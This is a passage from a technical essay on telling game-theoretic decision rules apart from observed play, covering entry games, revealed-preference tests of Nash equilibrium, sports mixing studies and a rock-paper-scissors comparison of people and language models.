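Suppose the agent enters whenever e_i is below z_i − 1, however attractive entry is to its rival. At z_i = 0 it enters 15.9% of the time, and t is 0. A maxmin player would do this if its payoff from entering, before the shifter and shock, were 0 when alone and −1 with a rival. So would an agent whose payoff was −1 in either case, so that it had no reason to think about its rival. So would a level-1 player whose payoffs were 0 and −2, because it assumes the rival enters half the time and the average of 0 and −2 is −1. The three behave identically at every setting of both shifters, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

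A value of −3 doesn't identify the rule either. A best-responder produces it if it loses 3 when its rival enters, and a joint-payoff player produces it if it loses 1 while its own entry lowers the rival's payoff by 2. A level-2 player gives the same value as the best-responder, because it expects a level-1 rival to enter when that rival has an overwhelming reason to.

One way to separate the three explanations for zero is to tell the agent what its rival will do. A maxmin player then has only one case to consider, and a level-1 player no longer needs its default guess:

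| Agent | Rival's choice not stated | Told rival stays out | Told rival enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, effect −1 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.159 |
| Unaffected by rival | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Level 1, effect −2 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.023 |

The last two columns reveal the payoffs, and the first column then shows the rule. The experiments with Jev are a precedent for this approach. Jev usually chose the best response when the prompt stated its opponent's action, but often failed to when the prompt did not. The comparison assumes that the agent believes the statement and that the statement doesn't otherwise change how the agent decides.

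A best-responder that always expects its rival to enter, whatever the rival's incentives, is a fourth candidate that would also match the maxmin row. The tester can separate these two rules by changing the game so that the rival's entry helps the agent. A maxmin agent would then guard against the rival staying out, while the best-responder would still expect it to enter.

### Pairs of agents

The two statistics available with two agents don't always distinguish the rules. Suppose two firms maximize their joint payoff, with effects of −1 and −2, and let s_1 and s_2 be what each would earn by entering alone. The joint payoff is s_1 if only firm 1 enters, s_2 if only firm 2 enters, and s_1 + s_2 − 3 if both do. Both therefore enter only when s_1 and s_2 are each above 3. Neither enters when both are negative. In all other cases, only the firm with the higher payoff enters.

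Two self-interested firms, each with an effect of −3, make the same choices if they play a pure Nash equilibrium and the more profitable firm takes every contested market. Each enters alongside its rival only if it would earn more than 3 alone. Xie proved the general result that joint-payoff play is observationally equivalent to Nash play in a game where both firms have the effect δ_1 + δ_2 and always settle on the most efficient equilibrium. The result extends to more than two players. For two firms that benefit from each other's entry, the equilibrium that matches joint-payoff play is the "risk dominant" one, which is roughly the safer choice when each firm is unsure what the other will do.

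Firms might plausibly select the efficient equilibrium. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, studied contractors deciding whether to bid on California highway projects. They found that an equilibrium was more likely to occur if it maximised joint profits.

The two pairs above are a counterexample to Proposition 5.1 as stated in the 2019 version of Kashaev and Salcedo's paper. The proposition relies on recovering the distribution of play, but the two pairs share that distribution because they choose the same actions at every combination of payoffs from entering alone. The earlier proof worked because the payoffs were already identified, whereas joint-payoff play reveals only the sum of the effects. Another result in the paper, which separates the three rules by comparing the t statistics, assumes that δ_1 and δ_2 differ.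 Adding that assumption to Proposition 5.1 would rule out this counterexample, since the Nash pair's effects are equal. The abstract of the journal version, *Discerning Solution Concepts for Discrete Games* (2021), again lists joint-payoff play among the rules that can be separated, so it is worth checking whether that result's conditions include unequal effects before relying on it.

For real firms, unequal effects are often a reasonable assumption. Xie argues that if an observer is confident that two firms differ, the data are strong evidence of collusion when they meet two requirements: the estimated effects are equal, and the firms always settle on the most efficient equilibrium. The economist Panle Jia had estimated the effects across 2,065 American markets at −0.68 for Walmart and −0.74 for Kmart, too close to tell apart statistically. Xie treated this only as a warning sign and went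 on to test the second requirement. The data strongly rejected the two requirements together, so Xie concluded that the chains had not colluded over entry.

When two copies of one model play a symmetric game, each copy's entry affects the other equally, so equal statistics are no evidence of collusion. If both statistics are −2, the copies may be best-responders that each lose 2 when the other enters, or joint-payoff players that each lose 1. A tester can distinguish these cases with an asymmetric game in which one copy loses 1 when the other enters and the other copy loses 2. If the copies value the stated points alike, the statistics will be in the ratio 1 to 2 for best-responders and equal for joint-payoff players. Equal statistics would still not show whether each copy's concern for the other is part of its rule or its payoffs.

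Unequal statistics are not conclusive either, because the two firms may be maximising a weighted sum of their payoffs. If firm 2's payoff counts double and a rival's entry changes firm 1's payoff by −1 and firm 2's by −2, firm 1's statistic is −1 + 2 × (−2) = −5 and firm 2's is −2 − ½ = −2.5. Kashaev and Salcedo consider only equal weights, so their test would classify this pair as rationalizable. Xie covers unequal weights and shows that the weights determine the ratio between the two firms' apparent effects. Joint-payoff play can also look like maxmin. With equal weights, if one firm gains 1 from its rival's entry and the other loses 1, the effects cancel and both statistics are 0.

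A pair might also cooperate in some games and compete in others. *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior* (Aradillas-Lopez, 2025) allows for either Nash or joint-payoff play in each market, without the observer knowing which. The method requires an observed variable that accounts for any link between the payoffs and the choice of rule. Applied to the American home improvement chains Lowe's and Home Depot, it found evidence of both rules, with cooperation less likely in larger markets. The method recovers each firm's effect on the other's payoff if the firms compete at least some of the time. If they always cooperate and the effects are constants, it recovers only the sum of the two effects.

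### What a tester can arrange

Someone testing AI agents can arrange conditions that economists have to assume. The tester can set the shifters at random, make the effects unequal and show both players the full payoff table. The tester can also draw the shocks from a bell curve and include them in the stated payoffs.

If the agents cared only about the stated numbers, there would be no hidden shocks, so the tester could see the distribution of play directly. The imitators of Proposition 4.5 would then fail at the first rich market. The t statistic would become the difference between two switching points. For example, if an agent enters once z_i exceeds 0 when its rival is certain to stay out, and once z_i exceeds 1 when its rival is certain to enter, its t would be 0 − 1 = −1.

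But an agent may have shocks of its own that the stated payoffs don't include, and the tester can't force it to care about those payoffs. The tester can at least check that β is not zero by seeing whether the agent enters more often as its own stated payoff rises.

The exclusion restriction is harder to guarantee, because a language model might react to a rival's enormous reward for reasons unrelated to what the rival will do. The tester can partly check this restriction too, by telling the agent that its rival will enter and then varying the rival's reward for entering. Neither a self-interested agent nor a joint-payoff player has any reason to respond, since the rival gets the extra reward whatever the agent does. An agent that responds violates the restriction, but one that doesn't may still violate it when it isn't told what the rival will do.

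Kashaev and Salcedo also assume that each player knows the other's shock, which is doubtful when the shock is randomness inside a language model. The t statistic remains valid without this assumption, because a large enough reward makes the rival's choice predictable whatever its shock, but recovering the distribution of play requires it. For games with private shocks, *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* (Xie, 2022) uses payoff shifters to test whether players' beliefs about each other are correct. The method compares settings of the shifters at which a player enters equally often. It assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs, but assumes nothing about the shape of the payoffs or the shocks.

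Real rewards are also bounded. For the firms with effects of −1 and −2, suppose the highest shifter available for firm 2 is 3. Firm 2 is certain to enter only when its shock is below 1, which happens 84% of the time. In the remaining markets, firm 1 may enter hoping that firm 2 will stay out. Firm 1's entry rate could be anywhere from 15.9% to 21.3%, which puts its statistic between −1 and −0.8. A shifter of 5 would almost eliminate this uncertainty. The tester doesn't know δ_2 in advance, so a practical approach is to raise the rival's reward until the agent's behaviour stops changing.

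*Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (Kashaev, 2018) shows that shifters with a limited range, rather than full support, can be enough if the hidden shocks follow a bell curve. The shocks still take every value, and completeness lets the observer analyse the data as if the shocks were visible. Few observations have extreme payoffs, so conclusions about those payoffs depend on the shocks following the bell curve exactly.

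Limited data affect the two stages of the test very differently. Estimating t takes few plays if the tester sets the agent's own shifter well. When an agent enters only 0.13% of the time, the tester needs about 44 times as many plays to locate its threshold as when it enters half the time. To avoid this, the tester can raise the agent's own shifter until entry is neither rare nor nearly certain, then subtract the increase afterwards. If β is known, 100 plays with the rival certain to enter and 100 with it certain to stay out give t a standard error of about 0.18, which is small enough to tell −2 from −3.

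Recovering the distribution of play takes far more data. Under completeness, every pattern of behaviour leaves some trace in the data, but it can be tiny. Suppose an agent's probability of entering swings smoothly from 0 to 1 and back each time its payoff rises by two standard deviations of the shock. After averaging over bell-curve shocks, the observed entry rate would move by only about 0.36 percentage points either side of 50%. Detecting a deviation that small at a single setting, with a margin of two standard errors, would take roughly 77,000 plays. Xie notes that economists usually assume a specific form for the payoffs and shocks because the general functions are so hard to recover from real data. Bajari, Hong and Ryan report that an estimator for games of this kind can perform well in moderately sized samples, but it assumes Nash equilibrium.

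## Removing actions from a game to test for equilibrium without knowing payoffs

Payoff shifters let an observer work out an agent's payoffs and then its rule, but another kind of test doesn't require knowing the payoffs. The observer removes some of the players' actions, changes nothing else, and watches how play changes. The payoffs can be anything, as long as they stay the same from one version of the game to the next. *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (Sprumont, 2000) shows what the observed choices must look like if the players are always in equilibrium. *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) credits Yanovskaya with a similar result in 1980.

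The idea comes from the study of single decision-makers, where it is called revealed preference. If someone picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, but picks coffee when juice is removed, no fixed ranking of the drinks explains both choices unless it ranks tea and coffee equally. Sprumont applied this reasoning to players who choose together.

### Two conditions on the record

Suppose the observer can offer each player any non-empty selection of its actions. For every such cut-down game, the observer records the pairs of actions that the players would settle on, which may be more than one. The record is Nash-rationalizable if each player has some fixed ranking of outcomes that makes the recorded pairs exactly the pure Nash equilibria of every cut-down game. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, states Sprumont's two conditions as follows:

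- *Persistence under contraction.* If the players choose a pair in one game, they also choose it in every smaller game that still contains it. Also, when only one player has a choice and at least one of its chosen actions survives a reduction, everything it chooses in the smaller game must be among its choices in the larger one.
- *Persistence under expansion.* If the players choose a pair in each of two games, they also choose it in the merged game, where each player has every action it had in either.

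The second half of contraction deals with ties. A player who would accept either tea or coffee from a menu of two can't accept only tea from a longer menu that includes both.

Equilibrium play must satisfy both conditions. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by switching actions alone. Removing other actions only removes possible switches, so the equilibrium remains. Merging two games that share an equilibrium also preserves it, because every switch from it in the merged game was already available in one of the two.

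The conditions are also sufficient. When Column's action is fixed, Row's choices from different sets of rows are like choices from a drinks menu, and the two conditions guarantee that some ranking explains them. Repeating this for every column gives Row's best responses, and Column's follow in the same way. If the players choose a pair of actions in a larger game, contraction implies that each would also choose its own action with the other's fixed, so both are best-responding. Conversely, if each would choose its own action with the other's fixed, expansion implies that they choose the pair in the larger game. The recorded pairs are therefore exactly the mutual best responses. Demuynck and Lauwers (2005), in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*, state this link between one-player choices and joint choices as a separate condition and prove that the two formulations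 are equivalent.

### The T/B game without its payoffs

In the earlier game with rows T and B, T paid Row 1 whatever Column did, B paid 2 against L and 0 against R, and L was dominant for Column. Suppose the observer knows none of this and records the following:

| Row's options | Column's options | Row picks | Column picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, B | L, R | T | L |
| T, B | L | B | L |
| T, B | R | T | R |
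| T | L, R | T | L |
| B | L, R | B | L |

The players choose (T, L) in the full game. When Column can play only L, (T, L) is still available, but Row switches to B. This violates contraction, so no fixed payoffs could make all these choices Nash equilibria. The choices also violate expansion, because the players choose (B, L) in both of the smaller games that combine to form the full game, but not in the full game.

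The record also rules out rationalizable play. Column picks L whichever row the observer leaves available, so R is dominated and we can delete it. Row prefers B when L is the only column left, so we can delete T as well, yet Row played T. This argument assumes that Row knows what the observer has learned about Column's preferences. The case against Nash play doesn't need that assumption, because equilibrium only requires Row to best respond to Column's actual choice.

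Joint-payoff play cannot explain these choices. If the players maximise their total payoff, then choosing (B, L) over (T, L) when Column has only L means that (B, L) has the higher total. Both pairs are available in the full game, so the players could not choose (T, L) there.

Maxmin play does fit, as the original payoffs show. So does level-1 play, provided T's average payoff is at least as high as B's. Higher levels don't fit, because *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) shows that a level-k player's action always survives k rounds of deleting dominated actions, and T is deleted in the second round. If Row had also picked B with R alone, B would dominate T, and neither maxmin nor level 1 could explain T in the full game.

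To separate the two remaining rules, the observer can raise Row's payoff from (B, L). A maxmin player who chose T will keep choosing it, however large the increase. Row prefers (B, L) to (T, L), so if T has the better worst case, B's worst case must be (B, R), which hasn't changed. A level-1 player switches to B once the payoff is high enough, as in the earlier example where it rose from 2 to 3. A switch therefore rules out maxmin, even if the observer knows only that the change improved (B, L) for Row and left the other outcomes unchanged.

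An agent that doesn't switch is harder to interpret. A best-responder that assigns L probability q switches when its payoff at (B, L) is above 1/q, so one that gives L a 20% chance needs a payoff above 5. A best-responder that is certain Column will play R never switches, and neither does an agent that doesn't value the extra points.

### Which violations count

A single play of each game would not justify these rejections. If all of Row's payoffs were zero, Row could pick any action in any of the games and still be in equilibrium. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) rules out indifference by requiring strict equilibria, in which a player who switches alone gets a lower payoff. Sprumont rules it out by assuming that the record contains every pair the players would accept. A tester can approximate such a record by repeating the game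 with L alone. If Row picks B every time, indifference is a poor explanation.

Even then, a violation of expansion is weaker evidence than a violation of contraction. Suppose two agents in a stag hunt always hunt stag when both actions are available to both of them. If the tester leaves either agent with only hare, the other hunts hare too. Expansion then requires (hare, hare) to occur in the full game, but it never does. The agents fail Sprumont's test even though they play an equilibrium every time, because they play only one of the full game's equilibria.

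*A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2026) shows how general this problem is. It treats preferences as known and asks which principles single out Nash equilibrium among all possible rules. Two of the principles, contraction and expansion, are close to Sprumont's. The third is that removing strictly dominated actions should not change the solution, and the fourth is that a solution must include any outcome in which every player uses a dominant action. A rule that satisfies contraction and ignores dominated actions can select only Nash equilibria. A rule that selects some equilibria but not all must violate either expansion or the principle about dominant actions. In the T/B game, the first result gives a second reason to reject equilibrium when payoffs are known, because removing the dominated action R changes Row's choice.

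Testing for contraction also detects rationalizable play that isn't an equilibrium. In the entry game, two cautious firms both stay out of a contested market. If a regulator barred firm 2, firm 1 would enter, even though it could still stay out. This violates contraction, so observing the same market with and without the ban would distinguish caution from Nash play, which the entry frequencies could not do. A tester can make this comparison by rerunning a game with an action removed, which economists can rarely do with a market.

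### What a passing record leaves open

Passing the test does not show that the players are acting independently. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Sprumont proves that when two players settle on a single outcome in every game, any record consistent with Nash equilibrium is also consistent with players who always choose each game's only Pareto-optimal outcome. That outcome also has the highest total payoff, so the record is consistent with players who maximize their total payoff as well.

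The same choices can be compatible with both identical and exactly opposed interests. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and each defects whenever it can, whatever options the other has. This fits two self-interested players with the usual payoffs. It also fits partners who maximise their total payoff, where each gets 3 if both defect, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. And it fits a zero-sum game in which Row gets 3 for defecting alone, 1 for cooperating alone and 2 otherwise, and Column gets the negative of Row's payoff.

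*Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou, 2000) points out that choices never reveal how a player ranks two outcomes if it can't switch between them alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation by changing only its own action, so an observer never learns which of the two outcomes the players prefer.

Sequential games can reveal more. Ray and Zhou study games in which players move in turn and the observer prunes branches. They test for subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Their three conditions are:

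- A player's choices between pairs of outcomes never form a cycle.
- If play reaches a given point, starting the game from there leads to the same outcome.
- At each point, the player to move prefers the outcome that follows to whatever would have followed another move.

In one of their examples, player 1 can stop or continue, and if player 1 continues, player 2 picks left or right. Player 1 stops when right is removed but continues when left is removed, and player 2 chooses left over right. In the full game, player 1 expects left and stops, which is consistent with subgame perfect equilibrium. Players who maximize their joint payoff could not make all these choices, because stopping would need a higher total than left, left a higher total than right, and right a higher total than stopping. The observer can therefore reject joint-payoff play without knowing any payoffs. The test depends on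 seeing choices from the full set of pruned games, though. Nishimura reports a result by Bossert and Sprumont that with limited data, every record fits backward induction, the reasoning from the last move to the first that produces such equilibria.

Records with several outcomes per game are also more informative. Lee shows that zero-sum play adds just one condition to Sprumont's. If the players choose both (U, L) and (D, R) in a game, they must also choose (U, R) and (D, L). So a record with both stag-hunt equilibria but neither mismatched pair can't come from a zero-sum game. Lee mainly wanted to let an observer who doesn't know the payoffs refute the idea that two agents are in direct competition, and so detect possible gains from cooperation. Lee adds that the condition can help even when the money payoffs are known, because people in an experiment may care about how much they earn relative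 to their opponent, which turns a game with symmetric money payoffs into a zero-sum one. A tester could use the same condition to check whether two agents care only about beating each other.

### How many games the test needs

A set of three actions has seven non-empty subsets, so a 3×3 game has 7 × 7 = 49 versions, including the full game. Neither player has a choice in nine of them, only one does in 24, and both do in 16. If each player has ten actions, there are over a million versions.

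Galambos shows that far fewer games can be enough. For each game in the record, the observer also needs the one-player games in which one player keeps all its options and the other has a single action. Testing the full 3×3 game therefore takes seven games: the game itself, three in which Row responds to a fixed column, and three in which Column responds to a fixed row. From these, the observer can see each player's best responses and whether the players choose mutual best responses in the full game. Testing a 10×10 game takes 21 games.

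If the observer can't choose which games to watch, checking the record is harder. When the players don't choose a pair of actions, the observer knows that at least one player preferred to switch, but not which player or to which action. Galambos proves that the general problem is NP-complete even for two players, so no known method is fast in every large case.

The choice of games also affects what the observer can reject. Barman and colleagues study records with one outcome per game in which any two games are either nested or share no outcomes. If such a record satisfies contraction, some zero-sum game explains it, so an observer who only adds actions can never show that two agents share any interests. Watching only the full game is even less informative, because any set of outcomes can be strict equilibria as long as no two share a row or a column.

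The number of plays is a smaller problem. The 40 versions that offer a real choice take 6,000 plays at 150 plays each, far fewer than the 72,000 decisions *FAIRGAME* collected from language models.

Randomising agents are harder to test because Sprumont's conditions cover only pure equilibria. Demuynck and Lauwers extend the test to mixed strategies, but the observer must see the probabilities themselves. In their example, a player picks U with probability 0.4 when the opponent plays L with probability 0.3, and again when that probability is 0.42. An expected-payoff maximiser mixes only if its two actions, U and D, have the same expected payoff. The difference between these payoffs is linear in the probability of L, so if it is zero at two probabilities, it is zero at all of them. The player should then accept any mixture when the opponent plays L half the time, but the record contains only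 an even split. Demuynck and Lauwers therefore reject Nash play, assuming that the player would refuse every mixture missing from the record. They add that if the observer estimates the probabilities from repeated play, the test can reject players who are in equilibrium.

When agents choose quantities, an observer can vary the limits on their choices instead of deleting actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a test in which an outside signal changes the combinations each agent can choose. The observer checks whether a single fixed set of payoffs would make every observed joint response a Nash equilibrium.

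### Whether a trained agent can supply the record

This test can be run on a language model by describing the cut-down game to it. The experiments with Jev came close to doing this. When they stated Column's action in the misleading games, Jev usually switched to the best response. Row makes the same kind of switch in the T/B record, so the argument that Jev wasn't playing an equilibrium doesn't depend on Jev valuing the stated payoffs.

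An agent trained by trial and error on one game may have no input that describes the rules. If the tester removes R from Column's options, the agent may not notice and may keep playing T. The tester then sees T played against L, against R and in the full game, which is what an equilibrium player would do if T were dominant. A maxmin agent could pass the test this way.

Removing the agent's own actions creates a different problem. A common method is to set the probability of the forbidden action to zero and scale up the rest. An agent that plays three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 plays the last two with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 once the first is removed. These new probabilities come from the scaling, not from how the agent would have reasoned about the smaller game. If the tester counts the most likely action as the agent's choice, removing the agent's other actions can never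 produce a violation of contraction, whatever rule the agent uses.

The tester could retrain the agent on each game with actions removed, but each entry in the record would then come from a different policy. That record could show whether the training method leads to equilibrium, but not which rule the original agent follows. The tester could avoid this problem by training one agent on games with varying options and including those options in its input, but this would not help with an agent that is already deployed.

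Even an agent that understands the cut-down game may value its outcomes differently than in the full game. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) discuss theories in which choices depend on a reference option or the status quo. Suppose Row values caution and gets an extra 1.5 from playing T whenever R is available to Column. In the full game, (T, L) is worth 2.5 to Row and (B, L) is worth 2, so T is the best response to L. When Column has only L, (T, L) is worth 1 and Row picks B. Row plays its equilibrium action in both games, but its choices are the same as the maxmin player's. If payoffs could change freely with the options, every record would fit Nash play, since the observer could assign payoffs that make the chosen pair the best outcome for both players in each game.

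One-player games offer a partial check. When Column has a single action, each of Row's actions leads to one certain outcome, and under every rule except level 0, Row picks the best one available. If Row picks x from x, y and z but strictly prefers y when z is removed, something other than those rules must explain it, such as noise or payoffs that depend on which options are available. Demuynck and Lauwers suggest a similar step for human players, screening out anyone who doesn't maximise expected payoff before the game begins.

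This check misses payoffs that depend on the opponent's options, such as Row's extra 1.5. In that case, the tester can leave R available and tell Row that Column will play L. A maxmin agent that believes this picks B. The agent that values caution still gets 2.5 from T, so it keeps choosing T.

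## Rock-paper-scissors, where maxmin and equilibrium prescribe the same play

Sprumont's conditions cover only pure equilibria, and some games have none. In rock-paper-scissors, for any pair of moves, at least one player would do better by switching, so an equilibrium player has to randomise. A maxmin player also has to randomise, and both play each move with probability one third, so their choices in this game can't be used to tell them apart. The choices can be used to distinguish both from an agent that tries to predict its opponent.

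### Why the two rules agree

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, v. Row has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has one that holds Row's average to at most v whatever Row does. If both use these strategies, Row averages exactly v and neither player can gain by switching, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

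Conversely, Row's strategy in any equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a maxmin strategy. Column can't gain by switching, so no switch by Column can lower Row's payoff. Row's strategy therefore guarantees Row its equilibrium payoff. Row can't gain by switching either, so no other strategy earns Row more against Column's equilibrium strategy. This means no other strategy can guarantee Row more.

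Earlier, the maxmin player compared single actions, but here it compares mixtures by their worst-case average payoff. Suppose a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Any single move can lose, so its worst case is −1. Playing each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. A player who chose rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each would lose an average of 0.1 a round to an opponent who always played paper. The even mixture is the only one that guarantees an average of 0.

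Rationalizability excludes no move, because each is a best response to another: rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. A player maximizing the joint payoff is indifferent because every outcome has the same total, and a level-1 player is indifferent because it expects random moves. A single choice of rock is therefore consistent with every rule. A long record can rule out equilibrium and maxmin play if it is lopsided, but if the three moves appear about equally often, every rule remains possible.

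### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Economists have looked for equilibrium mixing in professional sport, where players have years of practice and good reasons to be unpredictable. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, modelled a tennis serve as a game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver guesses which. Their illustration gives the server's chance of winning the point:

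| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Exactly one player wins each point, so the payoffs always add up to 1. Von Neumann's result also applies to such constant-sum games. In equilibrium the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65% of points with either serve.

In a real match, the observer knows none of these four numbers and can't see the receiver's guesses. But whatever the numbers are, equilibrium implies that both serves win equally often and that each serve is independent of the ones before. Like the tests that remove actions, a test of these predictions doesn't require a payoff table, but it assumes that players care only about winning.

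Walker and Wooders applied it to about 3,000 first serves from ten major matches, which they divided into 40 sets by server and side of the court. Win rates for left and right serves differed significantly in only one set, and chance alone would produce about two. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which students played a card game for small stakes, the differences were significant for 10 of 50 players. But the tennis players failed the second test because they switched direction too often.

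The tennis sample was too small to reliably detect some departures from equilibrium. If receivers in the illustration had guessed left half the time instead of two thirds, the test would have had only a 58% chance of detecting it. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the analysis with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches and a more powerful test. Men's win rates again fitted equilibrium closely, while women's did so only when the receiver was highly ranked. Both men and women still switched direction too often. For a player who serves left and right equally often overall, the estimated probability of serving right again after a right serve is 42% among men and 34% among women.

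Equal win rates are evidence about the receiver, not the server. When the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time, the server in the illustration wins 65% of points with any mixture, including serving left every time. The server's mixture matters because the receiver could exploit it. If the server went left 90% of the time, a receiver who always guessed left would cut the server's win rate to 59.5%. Checking whether the server's mixture can be exploited in this way requires the receiver's guesses, which the data don't contain.

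Penalty kicks avoid this problem, because the observer can see which way the goalkeeper dives. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found equal success rates across a player's options and no dependence between successive choices. *Game Plan* (2020) repeated the analysis with 12,399 kicks. Goalkeepers dived to their less natural side 38.5% of the time, against an equilibrium rate of 40.8%, and neither side could have improved its success rate by more than 0.4 percentage points by changing its play. This result describes the average kicker and goalkeeper, since few pairs meet often enough to be tested separately. In American baseball and football, however, Kovash and Levitt (2009) reported evidence against equilibrium in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*.

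*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the tennis result. It adds serves aimed at the receiver's body and analyses whole service games instead of single points. A small advantage on each point adds up over a game, so it is easier to detect. In all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface tested, the server could have won significantly more often with a different strategy. The paper estimates that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. The estimate assumes Djokovic would not adapt, and nobody has tried the strategy on court.

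Their explanation is that servers misjudge how well each serve will work, but choose nearly optimally given those mistaken beliefs. If so, these servers are best-responding but not in equilibrium, like Ann and Bob when each guessed the other's choice wrongly.

Anderson and colleagues also show that excessive switching can be consistent with equilibrium. If the direction of the last serve changes how well the next one works, which they call muscle memory, equilibrium serves can depend on earlier ones. Whether a sequence of serves refutes equilibrium can therefore depend on what we assume about payoffs.

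Even if players passed every test, their serves would not distinguish maxmin from Nash equilibrium. A server who had worked out an equilibrium would use the same mixture as one who only wanted protection against the worst-case receiver.

### An opponent with a weakness

An observer who controls the opponent can learn more. Suppose a bot plays rock 90% of the time and paper and scissors 5% each, and a win pays 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The average points per round against it are:

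| Play | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.65 |
| Always rock | 0.10 |
| Always scissors | −0.75 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0.67 |

A best-responder that has noticed the bot's habit plays paper and earns 2.65 per round. A maxmin player guards against everything the bot might do next, so it keeps to the even mixture and earns 0.67. Over 300 rounds, the best-responder earns 795 points and the maxmin player earns 200. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy whatever its opponent does also earns 200.

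With these payoffs the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players get 2 points in total when one wins and none when they tie. Von Neumann's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and maxmin and Nash can differ, as they did in the earlier T/B game, but here they still prescribe the same play. Against any opponent, the even mixture wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, so it averages 2/3 of a point. Every move also averages 2/3 against an opponent using the even mixture, so no strategy can guarantee more, and neither player gains by switching when both use it. The argument works for any payoffs that depend only on winning, tying or losing.

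The payoffs do change how a joint-payoff player plays. It now tries to avoid ties, and against this bot it is indifferent between paper and scissors, each of which avoids a tie 95% of the time.

One bot isn't enough to identify a best-responder, because an agent that always plays paper would also earn 2.65. The observer needs several bots with different weaknesses. Even then, some cautious agents would look like best-responders. Suppose an agent is sure from the record that the bot will play rock at least 80% of the time, and chooses the play with the best worst-case payoff under that assumption. It also plays paper, because paper guarantees 2.2 points a round, more than anything else does.

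### Three hundred rounds against fifteen bots

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with these payoffs. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own previous move. The other eight used patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one, and always played the move that would beat it. An opponent could exploit any of the 15 bots by working out how it chose its moves.

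The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models in late 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played every bot 20 times. Before each move, the model received the rules and the full game history in a fresh query.

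A player who mixes evenly among rock, paper and scissors wins a third of its rounds on average against every bot. Against the simpler fixed-pattern bots, people and all four models won far more often than that, so they were not using the even mixture that equilibrium and maxmin both prescribe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people won at a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the history grew longer. In a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues with 10-round games, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people.

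Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed-pattern bot, whose next move depended on the last result and on its own previous change of move. Against the next two most complex, the three stronger models beat chance, but people and GPT OSS 120B did not. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest adaptive bots, so they would have done better playing the even mixture. The stronger models won slightly more than a third.

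The instructions may have encouraged prediction. The experimenters told people that each bot's strategy was fixed, and the models' prompt included the instruction to "consider the opponent's strategy and decide on the best move". The results therefore show that the models can exploit a pattern when asked to look for one, but not which rule they would follow without that request or against an opponent that could exploit them.

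The prompt also reported wins, ties and losses but no points, so the payoffs depended partly on how each model valued those outcomes. Different payoffs can change the best response even when the prediction is the same. Against a bot that plays rock 40% of the time and paper 60%, scissors is best if a win is worth 3 and a loss −1, but paper is best if a win is worth only 1. An observer who assumed the first set of payoffs could see an agent best-responding under the second and wrongly conclude that it predicts badly.

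### Programs that predict the next move

Win rates show that the agents exploited patterns, but not how they did so. To find out, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to improve their scores. Each program took in the game so far and gave a probability for each of the agent's possible next moves. The system favoured programs that predicted well and were simple enough for a person to follow. The search started from a program that gave every move a probability of one third, which is the Nash prediction.

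They compared the resulting programs with three alternatives on games not used in the search. Their measure of fit is roughly the typical probability that a program gave to the move the agent made.

| Alternative | How it predicts | Compared with AlphaEvolve's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | One third for every move | Much worse for every agent |
| Learning model from behavioural economics | Learns which moves do well after each two-round history, and forecasts the opponent | Worse for every agent |
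| Recurrent neural network | Learns patterns in the sequence without a stated theory | About equal for people and GPT OSS 120B, worse for the other three |

The improvement over Nash is large but leaves much unexplained. A simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, compared with 0.333 for Nash.

For each agent, Wang and colleagues then examined the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. All five programs combined two methods. One learned the value of each move from past results, and the other forecast the opponent's next move and favoured the best response to it. The forecasts used different amounts of detail:

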